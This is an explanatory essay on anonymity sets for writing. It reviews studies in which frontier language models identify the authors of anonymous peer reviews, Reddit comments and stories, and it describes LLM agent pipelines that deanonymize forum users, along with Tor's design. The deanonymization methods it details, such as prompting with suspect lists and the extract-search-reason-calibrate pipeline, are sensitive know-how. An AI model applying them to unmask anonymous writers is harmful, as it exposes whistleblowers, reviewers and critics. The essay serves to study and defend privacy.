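# Anonymity sets for writing: can authors be hidden in a crowd from language models that recognise style?

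## What is an anonymity set, and how is its size measured?

An anonymity set is the group of people among whom an observer cannot tell who did a particular thing, such as sending a message or writing a text. Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers without signing, depends on such a group. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gathered 15,136 reviews from 3,342 reviewers for its 2020 meeting. A researcher who received a harsh review knew that one of these reviewers had written it but, as long as the conference kept its records closed, had little else to go on. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave these reviews to language models one at a time, with no list of reviewers and no access to the web. Although the conference's records had never leaked and the models had only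 the style and subject matter of each text to work from, the best model named the right person for 55% of the reviews.

Engineers have worked on anonymity sets for messages since the 1980s, and the Tor network now provides them for web traffic. Whether anyone can build them for writing is a newer question, and discussing it requires some of the older field's terms.

### The set depends on the observer

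The term "anonymity set" comes from *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988). In the paper's example, three cryptographers learn that someone has already paid for their dinner. They want to know whether it was one of them or the US National Security Agency, without exposing the payer if it was one of them. Each flips a coin that only he and the neighbour on his right can see. Each then says whether the two coins he can see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. If an odd number say "different", one of the three paid, and the other two cannot work out who.

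For larger groups, Chaum replaced the coins with secret keys shared by pairs of participants, and drew the participants as points and the keys as lines between them. Erasing the keys that an observer knows leaves one or more connected groups of participants, and each group is an anonymity set for that observer. The whole group is a single set to an observer who knows no keys, but one who knows them all sees sets of one person each, which protect nobody because "untraceability exists only among a set of possible actors".

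Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define a person as anonymous from an attacker's perspective when the attacker cannot sufficiently identify that person within the anonymity set. The term "attacker" implies no blame, and would include a court with a good reason to ask. They also assume that attackers do not forget, so the set for a given message can shrink over time but never grow. For example, the ICML reviewers of 2020 wrote before the models of 2026 existed, but their reviews were still exposed to those models.

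An anonymous text, such as an unsigned review, carries no name, while a pseudonymous one, such as a Reddit post, carries an invented name that its owner reuses. In *Why I'm Not an Entropist*, Syverson (2013) describes a pseudonym as preserving state from one communication to the next. Linkability is an observer's ability to tell that two texts or accounts belong to one person, even without knowing who that person is. A username links all its owner's posts by design. Unsigned texts ought to be unlinkable, and Pfitzmann and Hansen treat two messages as unlinkable when the attacker's probability that they share a sender is close to one divided by the number of senders. The ICML reviewers wrote four or five reviews each on average, so an observer who could sort the reviews by author would have four or five times as much text from which to identify each reviewer.

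### How a text points to its author

Pfitzmann and Hansen's core definitions assume that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of a message. Network engineers could accept this assumption because encryption hides content from anyone monitoring the network. It fails for published writing, since an anonymous reviewer, for example, wants the content to be read. Serjantov and Danezis made a similar simplification in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (2002). They acknowledged in a footnote that an attacker who sees an email in Russian arrive in Novosibirsk may think a Greek sender less likely.

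Stylometry infers who wrote a text from measurable writing habits. A long-standing method counts function words, such as "is" and "that", which grammar requires but which carry little meaning of their own. Writers choose them without much thought and use them whatever the subject. Other methods count punctuation marks, or short sequences of characters, which capture spelling, word endings and spacing. More recent methods train a neural network on texts by many authors to turn any text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts by the same person get similar lists.

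*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, illustrates the simplest method. The games company Machine Zone had sued an anonymous critic who posted on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and an appeal court declined to make the site help identify the critic. Wang asked what would have happened if the company had compared the post with its employees' memos and emails. To simulate this, Wang took 17 authors from a research corpus, each with about 6,500 words of known writing, and withheld one sample to stand in for the post. A standard classifier using only function words ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a blind guess. After Wang machine-translated the sample into German and back, the true author dropped to third.

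The classifier's task was authorship attribution, which means naming the author of a text, in this case from a closed list of 17 people. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author, and it suits an investigator who has a single suspect or cannot be sure that the author is on the list. Desai and colleagues gave their models a third task, attribution with no list, where any name in the world is a possible answer. This open-world search is harder than choosing among 17 people, but much easier to start, because nobody has to list suspects or collect samples of their writing.

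How well translating a text into German and back would protect its author depends on what the attacker knows. Wang's classifier was a static attacker, trained only on unaltered writing. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and trains on its output. In the Machine Zone case, the company would first put all 17 employees' memos through the same translator, and the classifier could then learn which of each writer's habits survive translation. Wang did not try this, and a demonstration with one text and one classifier illustrates the idea but provides little evidence of how well it works.

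Attackers also differ in how often they choose to answer, so their success is measured by both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the names an attacker gives that are right, and recall is the share of all the texts whose author the attacker correctly names. Claude Fable 5.2, the Anthropic model that did best in Desai and colleagues' tests, named the right author for 27% of the recent public texts when it answered every time. It gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of those answers, and 87% of these were right. Overall accuracy doesn't show that an attacker who kept only these answers would still name the right author for about 22% of the texts, and would be wrong about roughly one name in eight.

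### Why counting heads misleads

In Chaum's protocol the number of people in the set is a fair measure of protection, because the attacks he considered leave everyone in it equally likely to be the sender. Serjantov and Danezis pointed out that this isn't true of every system. Their example was the pool mix, a server that collects messages, holds some back at random and forwards the rest. Any message that ever went in might, with some tiny probability, be the one coming out now. Everybody who has ever used the server therefore belongs to the set, which grows without limit however few messages the server holds back. Writing has the same problem. Almost anyone who writes English could conceivably have written a given English review, so the size of that set doesn't show that the author is well hidden.

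What Serjantov and Danezis proposed to measure was the attacker's uncertainty. The attacker gives each candidate *i* a probability pᵢ of being the author, and the measure is the Shannon entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result, in bits, is the amount of information the attacker still lacks. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) interprets it as the average number of questions of the form "is the author in this group?" that an attacker with the best possible strategy would need. (The exact average can be higher, by less than one question.)

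Serjantov and Danezis called H itself the "effective size" of the set, and *Quantifying Mix Network Privacy Erosion with Generative Models* (2025) still uses the phrase that way. The name is confusing because H is measured in bits. Andersson and Lundin, in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics* (2008), preferred 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally likely people who would leave the attacker just as uncertain. This number is easier to picture, and it runs from 1, when the attacker is sure, up to the number of people in the set, when the attacker knows nothing.

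In *Towards measuring anonymity*, Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002) independently proposed entropy as a measure and divided it by its maximum, log₂ N for N candidates. The resulting "degree of anonymity" runs from 0 to 1 and compares the attacker's uncertainty with the best case for the author, in which all candidates are equally likely. It doesn't measure the size of the crowd, so even two equally likely candidates score 1. Díaz and colleagues tentatively suggested 0.8 as an adequate minimum. With two candidates, that score leaves the attacker about 75% sure of one of them.

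Suppose an attacker has 100 candidates for a text. One has a probability of 0.5, and the other 99 share the remaining half equally, at about 0.005 each. The most likely candidate contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits to the entropy, and the others together contribute 0.5 × log₂ 198, or about 3.8 bits. The total is about 4.3 bits, and 2 to the power 4.3 is about 20, so by this measure the author is as well hidden as in a group of 20 equally likely candidates. But an attacker who names the most likely candidate will be right half the time, compared with one time in 20 in the group of equally likely candidates.

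In *Measuring Anonymity Revisited* (2004), Tóth, Hornák and Vajda used a nearly identical pair of cases, with 101 candidates in the uneven one, to argue that the user should care about the highest single probability. Min-entropy, −log₂ of the largest pᵢ, puts that probability on the same scale of bits. In the example it is 1 bit, an effective size of 2. According to *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011), the head count fits an attacker who won't rule out any possible candidate, min-entropy fits one who makes a single best guess, and Shannon entropy is an average case in between.

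| Measure | 20 candidates, equally likely | 100 candidates, one at 0.5 | 2,501 candidates, one at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 20 | 100 | 2,501 |
| Effective size, Shannon entropy | 20 | about 20 | 100 |
| Effective size, min-entropy | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Degree of anonymity (0 to 1) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 2,501 multiplies the Shannon size by five but leaves the most likely candidate no better hidden. Pfitzmann and Hansen likewise note that "likely suspects" gain no anonymity when less likely people join the set.

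Min-entropy is the most relevant measure for someone who fears being named, because an employer looking for the author of a leak may well act on the first name on the list, however evenly suspicion is spread over the rest. Tóth and colleagues turned this into a requirement that no attacker may assign anyone a probability above a threshold Θ. Meeting it also guarantees a Shannon entropy of at least −log₂ Θ. But a high Shannon entropy doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met, since for any entropy, however high, one can construct a case in which one person has a probability of 0.5. The top suspect may also be innocent, as happens half the time in the example if the attacker's probabilities are accurate.

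Shannon entropy is still useful, for instance against an investigator who plans to keep collecting evidence until one name is left. It also remains common. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026), a study of anonymous payments on the Ethereum blockchain, uses it and calls the plain head count "naïve or optimistic". Syverson rejects the whole approach, arguing that it applies the wrong metric to the wrong model of the adversary. Murdoch's lecture slides, *Quantifying and Measuring Anonymity*, show that four metrics give four different answers about which system is better, and advise choosing a metric with a particular threat in mind.

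An experiment can estimate the min-entropy figure directly, because the effective set size is 1 divided by the attacker's rate of correct first guesses. The attacker identified the ICML reviewers correctly 55% of the time, so their effective set size was 1/0.55, or about 1.8, in a pool of 3,342. A stronger attacker could only lower it. The confidence that a model reports is a poorer guide. On the public texts, Fable 5.2's reported confidence averaged 17%, but 27% of its answers were right, so a set size calculated from reported confidence would tend to make the defence look stronger than it is.

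Even a measured rate is an average over people, and it can hide large differences between them. *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, a Low Entropy blog post about web privacy, gives the example of 100 people split into a group of 99 and a group of one. Revealing which group each person is in gives away an average of 0.08 bits per person, but it gives away 6.64 bits about the person who is alone, enough to pick them out of the 100. Similarly, some of the ICML reviewers may have been recognisable in everything they wrote and others in nothing.

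### Who is looking

Each of these numbers holds only for a particular attacker. Díaz and colleagues insist that a degree of anonymity is no longer valid once the attack changes, and that anyone who reports one should state the assumptions behind it. For published writing, the attacker to plan for can read the text and knows much of what the candidates have published under their own names. A language model trained on the public web already fits that description, and using one takes no effort beyond typing a question. This attacker cannot read the conference's database, the website's logs or the author's hard disk, but can use subject matter as well as style, and may know what the author did to disguise the text. Some candidates are more exposed than others. A professor reviewing for a conference may have two hundred papers online for comparison, while a first-year doctoral student reviewing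 for the same conference may have none.

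## How well can language models name the author of a text?

Before language models, an attacker who wanted to name an author needed a collection of signed writing to compare with the unsigned text. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) assembled 100,000 blogs, removed a few posts (usually three) from one of them, and had a classifier identify which blog they came from. Its first guess was right just over 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its first 20 guesses about 35% of the time. Earlier studies had handled about 300 authors. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post about the research, explains that the classifier reduced each post to about 1,200 measurements of style and ignored its topic as far as possible. Accuracy fell to about 12% when the classifier had to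 match a whole blog to a different blog by the same person.

The first language models tested on such tasks did not do well. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of Guardian articles and asked whether the same person had written both. To make the test hard, they paired articles by the same author on different topics, and articles by different authors on the same topic. There were equal numbers of each kind. The model identified only half of the same-author pairs, and about a quarter of the pairs it attributed to one author were by two.

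### One review and one prompt

Two years later, Desai and colleagues gave models the much harder task of naming an author without a list of candidates. They asked the model for a name, its evidence and its level of confidence, and told it to give its best answer even when unsure. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had been a program chair of ICML 2020, ran the tests on the ICML reviews by himself so that the rest of the team never saw the reviews. The team also tested writing that had appeared online since late September 2026, including Reddit comments, short stories and research papers.

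| Share of texts whose author the model named | ICML reviews | Reddit comments | Stories | Papers (any co-author) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 31.1% | 32.0% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 16.8% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 10.0% | 18.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 5.2% | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 5.3% | 2.4% | 7.6% |

The scoring of the ICML reviews was slightly generous because it accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Fable 5.2 scored 50.2% when names had to match exactly. Each model ran at its provider's default settings, which gave Fable 5.2 more time to reason than Opus 5.5. This probably explains little of the gap between their scores, because giving Opus 5.5 the same setting as Fable 5.2 barely changed its results in a separate test on Reddit.

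DeepSeek's model is the only one in the table that anyone can download and run privately. Its low scores fit with *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), which found that open-source models were ineffective when given only the candidates' names. They did consistently better with samples or descriptions of each candidate's writing. So for now, someone who wants to unmask an author without sending the text to a large AI company will usually have to collect writing samples first.

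An attacker can make the task easier by giving the model a list of suspects. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, and Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the 2020 list along with each of 2,000 reviews. Accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Because some reviewers had opted out, the list included the right name for only 84% of the reviews, and the model identified the reviewer in about nine in ten of those. The effective set size, measured by correct first guesses, fell from 1.8 to 1.3. An employer trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint would have a similar list.

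It is harder to establish which clues the models use. Some reviewers reveal who they are by citing their own papers. In a set of 1,559 published, signed reviews, only 106 contained such a citation. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those and 17% of the rest. Subject matter also helps, although Opus 5.5 could name very few reviewers from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. The models' own explanations mention both style and content. For a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, Fable 5.2 cited sentences with missing subjects, sentences beginning with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks, and described the combination of syntax and theme as typical of her.

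Explanations like this may not describe how the model reached its answer. Desai and colleagues checked the factual claims in explanations by four of the models and found outside support for 96% of the claims that could be assessed. But a model could cite accurate facts to support a name it had reached some other way.

### Which authors the models recognise

The Reddit results show how much a model's success depends on the author. Desai and colleagues collected 1,258 comments by 870 users and asked language models for the username behind each comment. They then counted how often each user had posted in the same community between June 2025 and May 2026. The last column below is 1 divided by Fable 5.2's success rate.

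| Posts and comments in the community that year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Effective set size against Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% | about 47 |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% | 7.8 |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% | 3.0 |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% | 1.9 |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% | 1.5 |

The top row rests on a single correct answer out of 47, so the true size for inactive users could be much larger or smaller. The overall rate of 31% is a poor estimate for Reddit as a whole, because every comment had at least 200 words of the user's own text and came from a community likely to contain long comments. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the users at least once, which is lower than the share of comments because active users contributed more of them. Its success rate ranged from 13% of comments in a community about anthropology to 79% in one about the programming language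 C++. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have trained their models on more of the programming discussions.

Posting activity is only a rough guide to how much of a person's writing a model has seen. A better guide was the model's rating, from 0 to 3, of its familiarity with the person's name, given without seeing any of their writing. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. Among Reddit accounts with similar levels of activity, Opus 5.5 named between 17% and 56% of those it rated as familiar, and at most 14% of the others.

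A reviewer's number of papers and citations had almost no relation to how often Fable 5.2 recognised the reviewer (correlations of 0.13 and 0.11). The correlation was somewhat stronger, at 0.31, for the number of times the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text. Desai and colleagues conclude that recognition depends on exposure during training. This is plausible, but they could not test it directly because the companies do not publish their training data.

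Writers can easily estimate their risk by asking a model the familiarity question about their own name. A low score is reassuring only about models of similar strength. Fable 5.2, for example, recognised nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

More reasoning can also help a model identify authors who are only slightly familiar to it. In a test on 442 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named about 90% of the users it rated very familiar, at every reasoning setting. For users it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. The direct comparison included only 19 accounts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But it fits with other research, cited by Desai and colleagues, showing that longer reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones. Testing a defence only at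 a model's default setting would therefore underestimate what an attacker could do at a higher one.

Fable 5.2 also did better with longer stories, naming the author for 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had about 30 stories, and better-known authors may have written more of the long ones.

### Recognition, memory and confidence

Memorising texts along with their bylines can't explain the ICML results, because the reviews had never been public. The other texts all appeared after Opus 5.5 was released, so it could not have trained on them, yet it named the user behind 17% of the Reddit comments and a co-author of 35% of the papers. The evidence against memorisation is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about ten days after the collection ended. Its stated knowledge cutoff was June 2026, but such cutoffs don't always cover the later stages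 of training.

The user's account may also reveal who wrote a text. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. Desai and colleagues then moved nearly all their tests to a direct connection that carries no personal details.

An attacker also needs to know which answers to trust. When Fable 5.2's confidence was above 25% on the public texts, 87% of its answers were right. The same threshold worked less well for other models. Above it, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol about half the time, and DeepSeek's model 7% of the time. DeepSeek's model gave an average confidence of 43% but was right about one time in 20, so someone who used it to look for a whistleblower would mostly accuse innocent people.

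Another way to check an answer is to ask the same question several times. Fable 5.2 gave the same answer in all five runs for about a third of the Reddit comments, and about three-quarters of those answers were right. When its answers varied, it usually switched between wrong names.

Even a confident and consistent answer doesn't prove authorship, because models can forge the styles they recognise. Desai and colleagues took 166 accounts that Opus 5.5 had rated as familiar and had identified from real comments. For each account, they gave the model only the username and a community and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. When shown its own forgeries, the model attributed at least one of the two to the imitated user for 45% of the accounts. Nobody tested whether the forgeries would fool human readers.

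### What one writer's test can show

Most people first heard of this ability through anecdotes. Piper (2026), a journalist with a great deal of writing online, reported several in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave unpublished drafts to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released that April. Claude named her from 125 words of a column about Ukrainian television, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. Both Claude and ChatGPT named her from a college application essay that was 15 years old.

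Piper tried to rule out a leak from her account. She used a private mode with the memory feature off, got the same result through a direct connection, and had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer. She also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and the model failed to name them.

Others soon tried the model on their own writing. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reported that the same model reliably identified a writer who claimed to be "one of the most minor Internet personalities". FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude recognised from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel and from a shorter passage of a eulogy for her mother. But the Hacker News user mtlynch discussed an attempt in which the model suggested three technology writers with quite different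 styles. The model seemed to mtlynch to be guessing from the topic and favouring prolific authors.

One reader of Piper's article gave a model her passages and at first kept getting other names, most of which came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own account settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. Another reader suggested that she was a natural guess because she was known for testing models this way. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" to every essay of a certain kind would pass her test without recognising anyone. To rule this out, one would have to give the model similar essays by other people and count how often it named her.

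These reports show that a model can sometimes name an author from a short, unpublished text in a genre the author has never published in. Coincidence is unlikely, because there are so many possible names and the same one keeps coming up. The reports can't show how often this happens, because the people most likely to try it have a lot of writing online, and successes are more likely to be published than failures. The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory*, a web page that collects such reports, has entries with titles like "Claude-4.7-Opus Can Truesight Linch" ("truesight" is slang for this ability). Desai and colleagues also counted the failures, and their results fit the pattern Piper found, in which models name prolific writers but mostly miss her less public friends.

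### Attackers who search and compare

The attacks described so far rely on information already in the model. An agent can instead use a model to search for candidate authors and compare their writing with the text. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built such an agent for news articles using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Their method, SALA (stylometry-assisted LLM analysis), uses ordinary software to measure features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words used only once. The model then receives these measurements with the texts and estimates how likely it is that the same person wrote them.

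SALA worked fairly well with a single suspect. In a test where the suspect had written half of the articles, it scored 0.67 with 10 samples of the suspect's writing and 0.83 with 500. The score combines precision and recall, and coin-flipping would get 0.5. With ten suspects, the score fell to 0.36. With no suspects given, the agent searched the web for 20 candidates, and the true author was among them for only 1.2% of articles. A prepared database of authors and their articles raised this to 78%, but the agent's first choice was right for only 7.8%.

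These figures come from an older model and from a genre in which writers follow a house style, so they don't establish the limit for such agents. They show that finding candidates can be harder than comparing them. A frontier model that has already learned from a writer's work can skip the search.

Other systems pay attention to what people reveal about themselves instead of how they write. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divided the work into four stages:

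- **Extract:** a model condenses everything a user has posted into a profile of facts, such as job, city and interests.
- **Search:** software turns each profile into an embedding and finds the most similar profiles in a large collection.
- **Reason:** a model compares the leading candidates and picks one or none.
- **Calibrate:** the system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker decides how sure it must be before giving an answer.

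Lermen and colleagues tested the system on 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum, so the correct matches were already known. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and had the system look for each person among about 89,000 users. At 90% precision it found 54% of the people, and at 99% precision it found 45%. An older method, adapted from one that had matched anonymous film ratings to public profiles, found 0.1% at either level.

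The most important factor for anonymity sets is the number of candidates. In a related test, the system identified 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, both at 90% precision. Making the crowd 89 times larger protected only 13 more people in every 100.

Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent access to the web and asked it for real names. It correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, again at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. In a smaller test on people who really were anonymous, it appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before release. The researchers had to check those matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

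The high success rates are probably somewhat inflated. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, and their posts probably reveal more than a careful user's would, even with names and links removed. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may raise the share of people found. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar in real attacks, because a well-calibrated system should not make more mistakes about ordinary users.

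That argument is weaker than it sounds, because everyone in the LinkedIn test had a matching account to find. In a real search, many people would have none, and any account named for them would be wrong. To examine this problem, Lermen and colleagues ran another experiment in which they split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to rejoin them. They calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision, so the threat remains but is much smaller.

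These attacks also use a whole posting history and work better as it grows. When the researchers matched users across Reddit's film communities by their opinions alone, the system found, at 90% precision, 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Disguising writing style would do little against an attacker who relies on the facts and opinions in the posts.

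### Large sets for some writers, sets of one for others

Fable 5.2's 55% on the ICML reviews combined reviewers it never recognised with reviewers it recognised most of the time. Some of the reviewers it usually recognised have an anonymity set of effectively one person against this attacker. They can do little about it now, because deleting their old posts does not remove what existing models have learned from those posts. The reviewers it never recognised still have a large anonymity set, at least until the attacker finds another source of information.

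A list of suspects is one such source, and it can put junior people at nearly as much risk as senior ones. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave older open models the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors, all experts in the same field. The best model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance and 11% for twenty human researchers. When a model narrowed the five candidates to about two, it kept the true author 54% of the time if that was the paper's most published author and 52% if it was the least published. Picking two at random would have kept the true author 40% of the time, so the model's advantage was modest, but it hardly depended on how much the author had published.

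Friends' writing can also give clues to an author's identity. When Piper gave Claude a message by a friend with almost no public writing, it named two other people from the same private chat group, one of them Piper. She thinks people pick up habits of style from those around them. If so, a model that has never seen someone's writing might still narrow the author down to a small group, and anyone who knew the group could then identify the author. A few informal trials can't show how common this is.

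Recognisable people also give the rest of a group less cover than little-known people do. Suppose that 100 people are equally likely to have written a text, and that a model confidently names the author of 90% of the texts by 50 of them, but of none of the texts by the other 50, who are little known. If it has no confident answer for this text, each recognisable person is only a tenth as likely to be the author as each little-known person. Each little-known person's chance of being the author therefore rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 55 (50 plus a tenth of 50). They are still well hidden, but only as well as they would be in a group of 55 equally likely candidates.

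## How does Tor make its users look alike, and what carries over to writing?

Adding people to a group protects its members only if an observer can't tell the newcomers from everyone else. The designers of Tor, which hides who is visiting which website, have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Tor uses a network of relays to conceal where each connection comes from, and a browser that makes its users' computers look alike to the websites they visit.

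### The relays

*Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004) describes a network of volunteers' servers, called relays, that pass traffic to one another. A user's software picks a route, normally through three relays, and agrees on a separate encryption key with each. It encrypts every outgoing message once with each key, and each relay removes one layer of encryption before passing the message on. The last relay sends the request to the website, which sees that relay's address instead of the user's.

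*About Tor*, a guide by the charity that maintains the software (the Tor Project), sets out what each observer can learn:

| Observer | Sees the user's address | Sees the destination |
|---|---|---|
| User's internet provider | Yes | No |
| Operator of the first relay | Yes | No |
| Operator of the middle relay | No | No |
| Operator of the last relay | No | Yes |

The operator of the last relay can also read the traffic if the website doesn't use its own encryption. A commercial proxy that sends everything through one server is simpler, but its owner knows both who the customers are and which sites they visit.

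The size of a message could still help an observer follow it through the network, so Tor cuts traffic into cells of equal size. A cell was 512 bytes in the 2004 design and is 514 in the Tor Project's current specification. If the data doesn't fill a cell, the sender adds zeros and the recipient ignores them, according to the Tor Project's *Cells (messages on channels)*. In *Counter Galois Onion*, a post on the Tor Project's blog, nickm (2025) points out that ordinary web encryption, which Tor could have used in several layers instead, tends to produce records of different sizes, and that programs implement it in ways an observer can often tell apart.

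### The browser

The relays would achieve little if websites could recognise the browser. A website can usually detect the size of a visitor's window, their fonts, their language and their operating system. Even if each of these is common, the combination may be unique, and the website can then track the visitor without knowing their address. An older design document from the Tor Project calls this "anonymity set reduction". Its example is a whistleblower with a rare build of the Firefox browser, an obscure operating system and a screen resolution found on only one type of laptop.

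The relays don't address this problem. Dingledine and colleagues deliberately left it to other software, and most people now use Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox. The Tor Project's *How Tor Browser protects you against browser fingerprinting* describes its main defences. The browser opens with a page area rounded to a multiple of 200 by 100 pixels, and if the user resizes the window, it adds blank margins to keep the page at one of a few standard sizes. It reports every Windows computer as running Windows 10 and every Mac as running OS X 10.15. Users can request web pages only in a small, fixed set of languages.

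According to the Tor Project's *Browser Fingerprinting*, the developers originally wanted all users to have exactly the same fingerprint. The Tor Project now describes this as practically impossible and aims for a small number of "buckets", each with many users. In *Updating the fingerprinting section*, a revision to the design document, Perry gives usability as the main reason complete uniformity failed, but keeps uniformity as a guiding principle.

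The developers also considered having each browser report random values, so that the same person would look different on every visit. The Tor Project has generally found uniformity more effective, partly because it is hard to generate random values that a website can't recognise as fake. For a similar reason, Tor Browser doesn't present every computer as a Windows machine. Fonts and other behaviour would often reveal that a computer was a Mac, and a Mac presented as a Windows machine is more conspicuous than an ordinary Mac.

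### Why ease of use is a security property

A network with few users offers little anonymity, however good its design and encryption. Dingledine and Mathewson argued in *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006) that people should therefore choose an anonymity system partly by how easy other people find it to use.

They compared anonymous email systems that hold messages back for a long time with faster networks such as Tor. The long delays make it difficult even for someone watching the whole network to match senders with recipients. Tor is fast enough for web browsing but offers weaker protection against such an observer. Even for an email that isn't urgent, the slow system can be the less safe choice. If most people find it too inconvenient, its anonymity set may be so small that the system "never protects us enough", while the faster network would at least protect its users from weaker attackers.

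The same argument counts against giving users options. One early anonymous email network let users pad messages to hide their length, but made them choose the padded size. Anyone who chose an unusual size stood out. Dingledine and Mathewson recommend that even experts keep the default settings in many cases, because they can lose more anonymity by leaving the majority than they would gain from a better setting.

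Users who make mistakes also weaken the protection of those who don't. In 2006, some programs revealed which site they were about to visit by looking up its address outside Tor. If Bob's computer always does this, an observer who sees an anonymous visit without such a lookup can rule Bob out.

Anonymity also depends on who is in the crowd. A company can't build an anonymity network just for its own staff, because every connection from the network would then point to the company. Dingledine and Mathewson imagine a network with only one user. If a thousand Communists join, that user becomes anonymous, but everyone assumes they are a Communist. If a thousand ordinary citizens join as well, membership reveals much less. The people who most need protection therefore depend on people who hardly need it, and a new system has to attract those who hardly need it first, while its anonymity sets are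 still small.

### What Tor doesn't hide

Someone who can watch both ends of a connection can match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out by its timing and volume. Dingledine and colleagues never claimed to prevent this, and the Tor Project says researchers know of no practical way to do so reliably in a network fast enough for browsing.

Tor limits how often an attacker can watch both ends of a user's route. Suppose an attacker watches a tenth of the relays. If a user picks a new first and last relay for every route, each route has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of using watched relays at both ends. After 300 routes, the user has only about a 5% chance of never having used such a route. Tor therefore makes each user keep the same few first relays, called entry guards. A user with one guard has a 90% chance of getting an unwatched one, and this attacker then can't match traffic at the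 two ends for as long as the user keeps that guard. Tor uses this design because, for most people, being caught once is about as bad as being caught every time. The same is true of an anonymous critic who posts every week, since an employer has to recognise only one of the posts.

Tor also can't protect people from what they reveal themselves. The Tor Project's *Am I totally anonymous if I use Tor Browser?* warns that anyone who gives a website their name or email address is no longer anonymous to that site. *About Tor* adds that the browser "can't do anything about the text that you type into forms". That text usually includes unsigned reviews and forum posts. Tor can keep the website from learning where a post came from, but any reader can still give the post to a language model and ask who wrote it.

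### Which of Tor's conditions can writing meet?

Tor's protection depends on messages that look alike from outside, contents that observers can't read, default settings that nearly everyone keeps, and a large, varied crowd of users. Published writing can partly meet some of these conditions, but anyone can read its contents.

Encryption works for Tor because the people who carry a message don't need to understand it. A published text has to be readable by its audience, which usually includes the attacker. An encrypted anonymous review would look like any other encrypted file, but a recipient with the key would see everything in it that could identify the reviewer.

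Padding fails for a related reason. Tor's software adds zeros to a cell and removes them at the other end, so the message arrives unchanged. But whatever a writer adds or changes to disguise a text stays in the version people read. These changes therefore have to read well as well as hide the author, and they may alter the meaning.

Tor Browser is a closer model for writing than Tor's relays are. A website needs the window size to lay out a page, so the browser rounds it to a common value rather than hiding it. The equivalent for writing is style normalisation, which rewrites many people's texts towards a common style. Some of this is easy, because a program can standardise spelling, quotation marks and spacing without affecting the meaning, and a conference can require all reviews to be about the same length.

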